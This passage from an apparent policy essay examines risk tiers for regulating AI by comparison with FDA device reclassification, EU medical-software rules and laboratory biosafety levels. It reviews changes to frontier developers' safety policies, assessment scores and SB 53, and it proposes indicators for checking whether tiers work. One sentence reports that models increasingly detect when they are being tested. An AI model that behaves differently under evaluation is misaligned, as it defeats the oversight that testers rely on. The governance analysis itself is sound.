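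Old systems should not keep a lower tier just because they are old. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its rules for them apply, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption spares companies from reassessing products built under earlier law, but it also gives providers a reason not to improve old systems. And a system can stay exempt even if it proves more dangerous than anyone thought, as long as its design hasn't changed significantly.

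## Lowering a tier or moving its boundary

A system can also be in a higher tier than it needs to be. Suppose the boundary on a test of dangerous ability is 42 and a model scores 45. The model can move to the lower tier in three ways. A better test may give it a score of 38, so the regulator moves only that model. The regulator may learn that a whole type of system, such as translation software, is safer than it had assumed, and move every system of that type. Or the regulator may raise the boundary to 48, which moves every model that scored from 42 to 47, even if no one has learned anything new about them.

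Lowering one model's tier, lowering a whole type's tier and moving the boundary all leave the developer with less to do, but they need different evidence. A careful retest is enough to lower one model. To lower a whole type, the regulator has to know how much its members vary, because the most dangerous one will get the lighter rules too. To move the boundary, the regulator has to know how much harm a system that scores 45 could do, which it can't learn by retesting.

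### How the FDA lowers a class

The FDA can start a reclassification itself, or a device's maker can petition for one. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2018), the agency publishes a proposed order, considers comments and then publishes a final order. For device types on sale before the 1976 law, it must also convene an expert panel. The panel is optional for newer types that the law put in Class III automatically.

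The FDA must rely on valid scientific evidence that is open to the public, so it can't cite trade secrets or the contents of a pending application (Federal Register, 2018). It may re-evaluate old data if medical science has changed.

In January 2020, the FDA used this procedure to move one kind of image-analysis software from Class III to Class II. The software marks possible abnormalities on mammograms, breast ultrasound images, and chest and dental X-rays. The agency had approved 11 such products since 1998 and knew of three recalls and one incident report. The only recall in the previous ten years involved a product that had gone on sale without approval. Similar software for finding lung nodules and colon polyps on CT scans was already in Class II and had never been recalled.

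The proposal matched special controls to each of five risks: false alarms, missed abnormalities, use with the wrong patients or equipment, failure to follow the reading procedure, and software breakdown. The most demanding control requires makers to show that clinicians read images better with the software, using enough cases to measure its performance in important patient groups. Labels must describe the training users need and the situations in which the software may fail. Makers still need 510(k) clearance, and the lower class doesn't cover software that recommends a diagnosis or sorts cases by urgency.

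One commenter wanted manufacturers to collect data on their devices after sale. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) rejects the idea because nearly 20 years of experience had given no sign that such data collection was necessary. The agency still kept its power to order surveillance later.

The short list of incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, people may never connect the later cancer with the software. The required reader tests are a better reason to trust the decision because they count missed tumours directly.

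The FDA took almost five years to go from its first public notice, in April 2015, to the final order. It took slightly less time to raise the class of surgical mesh after its advisers recommended doing so. Because a delay in raising a class can injure patients, while a delay in lowering one costs makers money, an AI regulator should be quicker to raise a tier than to lower one.

### When a clean record is enough

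A clean record is good evidence if someone has looked for failures that would be common enough to find. Suppose a regulator checks 3,000 urgent messages that the clinic's AI has ranked and finds none ranked too low. If the AI made that mistake with 1 urgent message in 1,000, the chance of finding no mistakes would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the true error rate is lower than that 1 in 1,000.

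Catastrophes are too rare for a record without one to justify lowering a tier. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 2 percent a year, there would be an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.98^10). Moving a model that might cause mass harm to a lower tier requires other evidence, such as poor results on well-designed tests of its dangerous capabilities or better defences in the outside world.

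US agencies lowered the containment level for growing SARS-CoV-2 partly because defences such as vaccines had improved. An AI model that finds software flaws could likewise move to a lower tier once companies had fixed the flaws it can find. Either level would need to rise again if the defences weakened, for instance if a new variant escaped the vaccines.

### The EU's proposal for medical software

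Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sets the class of medical software. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says the current rule puts almost no software in Class I, so nearly all makers need a certificate from a notified body. On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the rule as part of a wider revision.

Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, writes that, according to an evaluation, the current device rules had led to unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients. These problems are reasons to reconsider the boundary, but they don't show that the software is safer than the rule's drafters thought.

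Lawyers disagree about what the new wording would do. Gleiss Lutz expects Class I to become the general rule for software that diagnoses, treats or monitors disease. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025) also predicts that some software would move to a lower class and no longer need outside certification. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all medical software would stay in Class IIa or above, even software for non-serious conditions. The Commission could settle much of this disagreement by publishing a list of typical products with their old and new classes.

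The change could also affect a device's tier under the AI Act. Covington notes that a device that drops to Class I, and so no longer needs outside assessment, could fall outside the Act's high-risk duties. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to keep medical technologies under those duties, according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026). The industry group had wanted separate rules for its sector and said it would keep pressing for them in the device revision.

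The revision is not yet law. According to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), member states had no common position in June. They broadly welcomed the proposal, but several worried about the combined effect of its simplifications. The Commission had estimated the savings without a full impact assessment, arguing that the main features of the law would stay the same. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December, while the Council expected Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027.

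### Anthropic's revisions for replication and insiders

Anthropic's 2023 policy automatically required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there (autonomous replication). In October 2024, the company changed this boundary to a checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explains that it had originally wanted some boundary in place while it studied the threat, and later concluded that this level of ability did not require ASL-3.

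By May 2025, the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. The main objection is that Anthropic turned a requirement into an aim and explained this by a change of judgement instead of a new measurement. This probably mattered little in practice, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 seven months later for other reasons.

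Shortly before activating its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats the standard covers. This change is harder to defend. The new text excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a term Anthropic defines by access rather than expertise. It includes anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees without such access, who would find it much harder to steal a model.

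Anthropic argued that jailbreaks matter more than theft at this level, and said that few employees could steal a model. But if one employee published the weights, everyone could have an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not patch that as it can patch a jailbreak. The standard is still meant to stop criminal gangs, but it no longer covers an engineer with access whom a gang has bribed.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

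Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards kept risk acceptable. GovAI traces exceptions to this commitment back to the policy's start in 2023, when it allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Under a broader exception in the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a boundary without equivalent ones, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

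Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds to what others have already created. Suppose each of ten developers adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Together they add about 2 points, but a policy based on marginal risk alone would never require any of them to stop, because each can call its own share small.

Version 3.0 replaced the general commitment with three narrower ones that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

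| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no rival will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

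These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It stopped general releases of new advanced models in November 2026, though the policy did not require it to.

GovAI reports another reason for the change besides the fear of losing ground to less careful developers. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a boundary, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

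GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but became more positive. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted it would pause, and feared that keeping the exception would tempt it to understate its marginal risk. They also point out that existing safeguards stayed in place. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals.

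They say Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and might lower them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Two evenly matched developers following the old rule would both keep strong safeguards until one weakened its own. Under the new rule, both could keep weak safeguards while each waited for evidence about the other.

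The most serious criticism, made by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI agrees that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding. The May 2025 version stated the commitment in the first sentence of its summary but put the exception in footnote 17. Anthropic should have made the exception prominent when people were deciding whether to rely on the promise.

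The rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers, along with references to cyber operations. GovAI found no explanation for these changes in the policy. Cyber operations had only been under assessment and had no formal boundary. Still, less than four months later, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made their safeguards partly dependent on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. The same version of the framework also removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. Google DeepMind warned in its February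 2025 framework that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A single developer with weak safeguards could therefore give both companies a reason to weaken their own.

### A test for a legitimate lowering

Five conditions separate a lowering that deserves trust from one that merely suits the developer:

- New evidence shows that the risk is lower than people thought, or that it has fallen.
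- The people who decide don't gain from the lower tier.
- The decision maker has no release waiting on the change.
- The evidence and reasons are public.
- The stricter treatment can return if the decision proves wrong.

| Change | New evidence about risk | Disinterested decision maker | No release waiting | Public record | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-analysis software, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, starting with surveillance orders |
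| Containment for growing SARS-CoV-2 | Yes | Mostly, though NIH funds such research | Yes | Yes | Yes, through new guidance |
| EU Rule 11, proposed | Little, mainly evidence about costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slow, through new legislation |
| Anthropic on replication, 2024 | Little | No | Unclear | Yes | Partly, through more testing |
| Anthropic on insiders, 2025 | No | No | No, Claude Opus 4 came out that month | Yes | Only a promise to improve at higher levels |
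| Anthropic on competitors, 2026 | Little, mainly evidence about rivals and politics | No | Unclear | Mostly | Only if rivals improve or Anthropic leads |

Anthropic does best on the public record. It lists earlier versions of its policy with their dates and provides marked-up comparisons for several of them, though not for the February 2026 rewrite. A developer that writes its own policy can't meet the second condition by itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Requiring the trust's consent for any loosening would be an easy improvement, and requiring a regulator's consent would be better.

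Timing is easier to fix, because a looser boundary could apply only to models whose training starts after the change. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the earlier insider standard. A developer correcting a real mistake would have to wait for its next model to use the new boundary, but this is a minor drawback when new models appear every few months.

A regulator should be able to restore a higher tier without another long argument. Suppose it lowers the clinic's AI after the clean check of 3,000 urgent messages. It could announce in advance that the old tier will return if the AI ranks more than six messages too low in a later sample of the same size. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample would exceed that limit by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Such a rule can't help once a lower tier has allowed a developer to publish a model's weights, so the regulator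 should demand the strongest evidence before it lowers a tier that prevents publication.

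## Checking whether the tiers work

A regulator that can raise or lower a system's tier also needs to know whether it has put systems in the right tiers. If it has, serious harms will come mostly from systems in the tiers where it expected them, and few systems will be moved up only after they have hurt someone. Different assessors will also usually put a system in the same tier, and the most expensive requirements will apply to the systems that could do the most damage.

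A lack of incidents in the top tier is hard to interpret, because the systems there may be dangerous but well controlled, or harmless and never in need of the safeguards. Serious harm from the lowest tier is more informative. Suppose the clinic's AI is in that tier because it only finds test results, and a patient dies after it shows the nurse someone else's results. The regulator should then ask whether all such tools belong in a higher tier.

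### Why raw incident counts mislead

Regulators watch the higher tiers more closely, so they learn of a larger share of the problems there. In a hypothetical example, a regulator learns of 90 percent of the harmful systems in the higher tier but only 10 percent in the lower one.

| | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1,000 | 50 |
| Systems that cause serious harm in a year | 40 | 10 |
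| Harmful systems the regulator learns about | 4 | 9 |
| True rate of harm | 4% | 20% |
| Rate the regulator sees | 0.4% | 18% |

The lower tier does four fifths of the harm, although a system in the higher tier is five times as dangerous as one in the lower tier. Going by the reports alone, a regulator would conclude that the higher tier does most of the harm and that a system there is 45 times as dangerous. If the regulator started catching half of the harmful systems in the lower tier, reports from that tier would rise from 4 to 20, even though nothing had become less safe.

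The remedy is to examine a random sample of systems from each tier in the same depth. If 4 percent of lower-tier systems cause serious harm and the examination always reveals it, checking 75 randomly chosen lower-tier systems gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful system.

Close monitoring also produces many reports of events that hurt nobody. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports that US laboratories sent to the CDC from 2004 to 2010 about releases of closely regulated pathogens and toxins. Only 11 involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) found that 96.6 percent of 1,058 people exposed in Canadian laboratories between 2016 and 2024 did not become infected.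 Such reports are useful warnings, but a regulator that counts them together with injuries will make the tier it monitors most closely look the least safe.

### Device recalls by route to market

The best comparison of regulatory routes for medical devices follows every device over time instead of starting with those that were recalled. Dubin and colleagues did this for devices that reached the US market from 2008 to 2017.

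| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Had a recall of the most serious kind | 0.8% (216 devices) | 5.2% (16 devices) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

Serious recalls per device are more common in the route meant for the most dangerous products than in other routes, as we would expect if the tiers work. Part of the difference is probably due to closer monitoring, since the FDA more often requires studies and surveillance of these devices after approval.

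By count, however, 93 percent of the devices with the most serious kind of recall came through the lighter route, 510(k). That doesn't justify sending every device through premarket approval, because reviewers would have faced about 90 times as many of the most demanding applications. The FDA cleared about 2,800 devices a year under 510(k) and approved 31 by the stricter route.

Earlier research that counted only recalled devices made the 510(k) route look worse. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a study of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, in which 71 percent of the devices had 510(k) clearance. The FDA was still clearing some Class III devices under 510(k), including thirteen of the devices in that 71 percent, so comparing routes is not quite the same as comparing tiers.

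The definition of a device matters even more. Another study counted nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval over nine years and put their chance of the most serious type of recall at 0.45 percent. Dubin and colleagues put it at about 6 percent, and suspect that the other study counted each approved modification as a new device. An AI regulator would face the same problem with models that change every few weeks, and should decide in advance whether an update counts as a new system.

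#### AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent) in 182 recall events. Of these events, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

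The overall recall rate is lower than the 11.4 percent that *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives for 510(k) devices outside plastic surgery, cleared from 2008 to 2023, but many of the AI devices were new and had had less time to fail. The early recalls are more worrying because they suggest that the review before sale missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. An AI scheme could likewise make a model's first rating expire after a year unless the developer supplies such data.

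Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of much the same devices, found a weaker link. Recalls affected 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. But after adjustment for other features, the estimated one-year risk for a typical device was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Whether the product included hardware made a larger difference.

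Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but had 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies' products may also have more users, and so more people to notice a fault.

A recall shows that somebody found a problem with a device, but it doesn't show that patients were worse off. A device that does patients no good may also never be recalled. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, almost no cleared AI medical devices have been tested to see whether they improve patients' health.

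### Laboratory infections and escapes

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) published the fullest recent review of laboratory accidents, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They searched journals, databases and online reports and found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes.

| Risk group of the microbe | Infections | Escapes |
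|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 (81%) | 3 (19%) |
| 3 | 39 (13%) | 12 (75%) |
| 4 | 3 (1%) | 1 (6%) |
| Unassigned, or 2 or 3 depending on the country | 16 (5%) | None |

Risk Group 2 pathogens cause most of the infections, partly because far more people work with them. A single *Salmonella* outbreak among students and laboratory staff also accounted for 109 of the 309 cases. Escapes, which can harm the public, mostly involved Risk Group 3 pathogens.

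Nobody knows how many laboratories there are at each level, so these counts can't be turned into rates. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites totals of 43, 69 and 110 for the world's BSL-4 laboratories, although the 69 include some under construction.

Canada has better data because licensed laboratories must report exposures. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, counted 71 exposure incidents at 1,052 licence holders, with one confirmed infection and two suspected. Their figures imply about 49 Risk Group 2 exposures per 1,000 Risk Group 2 licences and about 360 Risk Group 3 exposures per 1,000 licences for Risk Group 3 or security-sensitive agents, a rate about seven times as high. Some of the Risk Group 3 exposures may have happened in hospitals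 licensed only for Risk Group 2, when a patient's sample unexpectedly grew a Risk Group 3 pathogen, in which case the work was in the wrong tier at the time of the accident.

#### Wrong level or poor practice

To check whether biosafety levels work, researchers need to know the level at which each accident happened, but they rarely do. Blacksell and colleagues recorded the microbe's risk group but not the laboratory's biosafety level. Bang, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development*, looked for the level in reports of 338 infections from 2011 to 2020 but published no figures for it. The type of laboratory was unknown in 67 percent of these cases, and the event that led to infection was unknown in 84 percent. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* lists 14 reports from the Asia-Pacific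 region between 2001 and 2016, only three of which give a biosafety level.

The known causes point mainly to poor practice. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69 percent of the infections and ten of the 16 escapes to procedural errors. In the largest escape, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and more than 10,000 people caught brucellosis. In Canada, human factors such as slips and shortcuts contributed to 62 percent of the 2024 incidents.

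However, Blacksell and colleagues count choosing the wrong protective equipment or containment device as a procedural error, so some of these cases may be classification mistakes. *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* (Ravnholdt, Ratnesar-Shumate and Santarpia, 2025) mentions two researchers who fell ill after mixing a dangerous strain of *E. coli* by machine on an open bench. They broke the rules if the laboratory was working at BSL-2, which requires a cabinet for anything that might spray, but if the laboratory had rated the work BSL-1, it had chosen the wrong level.

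According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, all six SARS escapes in 2003 and 2004 came from BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories. In Singapore, a student caught SARS in a BSL-3 laboratory from a contaminated sample of West Nile virus. Investigators found poor records, defective equipment, air-filter problems and too little training. Assigning the work to BSL-4 would not have fixed the records or trained the student. An AI regulator that responds to every accident by raising a tier could miss similar failures, so it has to check whether the existing safeguards were working.

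Better reporting would help. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* says that laboratories often record accidents without telling national authorities, and that staff may not report them for fear of reprisals. It recommends that reports include root causes and near misses. It also notes that BSL-3 covers both routine hospital diagnosis and large experiments with wild animals, so even an accurate accident rate for the whole level would average very different risks.

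### Assessments of AI frameworks and SB 53

AI has no comparable record of outcomes by tier. The tiers are new, the worst harms are rare, and the most detailed assessments examine what developers have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. The table shows the median score for each part of the assessment and the score a developer would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

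| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the largest gap, which suggests that many developers could improve it without waiting for new science. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit, and most scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. None committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it doesn't already track. All scored below 25 percent on saying how much risk they would accept, and without that figure outsiders can't tell whether a boundary is too high. For loss of control, most frameworks offered research plans instead of safeguards. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

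The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so 34 percent does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. The scores also cover only written commitments, not whether developers keep them or how well those commitments work. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. The model's hacking ability exceeded a threshold in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework contained no such thresholds.

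Assessors also disagree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, because it looks at more than the frameworks. SaferAI, which did the 2025 assessment, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores are already partly out of date, because Anthropic replaced its policy two months later.

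California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. That could encourage developers to make few or vague commitments, which are easier to keep, so a perfect compliance record would be poor evidence of safety.

In November 2026, a year after SB 53 passed, Scott Singer and colleagues examined the law for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe its approach as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The state still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also needs stronger outside assessment, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates its own development. Their study is a guide to implementing the law, so it offers little evidence about how much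 harm the law has prevented.

Both assessments judge policies and compliance more than results. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so testing can provide only some of the missing evidence about results. SB 53's incident reports could eventually provide more if the state also records each system's safeguards and number of users.

### Six figures to collect each year

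A regulator or a company's board could begin with six indicators. It should adjust the initial trigger values after a year or two of data.

| Indicator | Result that should prompt a change | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of systems that a second assessor puts in a different tier | More than 20%, or three quarters of the differences in one direction | Clarify the boundary, or take the first rating away from developers |
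| Time from the first evidence of a new capability to the new tier's safeguards | A median above three months, or any case above six | Test more often, or build safeguards earlier |
| Share of upward moves that came only after harm | More than 10%, or any case of mass harm | Add the missed warning sign to the review triggers |
| Serious problems per 100 systems in each tier, from equally thorough random checks | A lower tier's rate reaches that of the tier above | Lower the boundary, or move the type of system responsible |
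| Share of planted faults that each tier's safeguards catch | Below 90%, or a clear fall since last year | Repair the safeguards before changing the tier |
| Cost of each requirement, and the real and planted problems it catches | High cost and nothing caught for two years | Replace the requirement or drop it |

The second assessor should rate about 100 randomly chosen systems without seeing the first rating. In the earlier example with four tiers, an imperfect test put 19 percent of systems in the wrong tier, and two such tests with independent errors would disagree on about 27 percent. Those systems were spread evenly along the scale. Most real AI systems are probably far from any boundary, so they should produce less disagreement, and 20 percent would be a bad result. If the second assessor chose the higher tier in 15 or more of 20 disagreements, that would suggest developers are rating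 their systems too low, because random errors would produce such a result only 2 percent of the time.

The time taken to move a system to a new tier must be measured from a date that the developer can't choose. For surgical mesh, more than seven years passed between the FDA's first warning and the final order that raised its class. For AI, the regulator could start from the earliest test result, incident or outside report that pointed to the capability, even if nobody recognised its importance at the time. Developers should keep old versions of their models so that testers can run new tests on them to find out when a capability first appeared.

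The rates will mean little in a very small tier. Canada had only two licences for Risk Group 4 in 2024, so one accident would have produced a rate of 500 per 1,000 licences. If the top AI tier contains five models, the regulator should investigate each serious incident and near miss in that tier individually and use rates only for the larger tiers.
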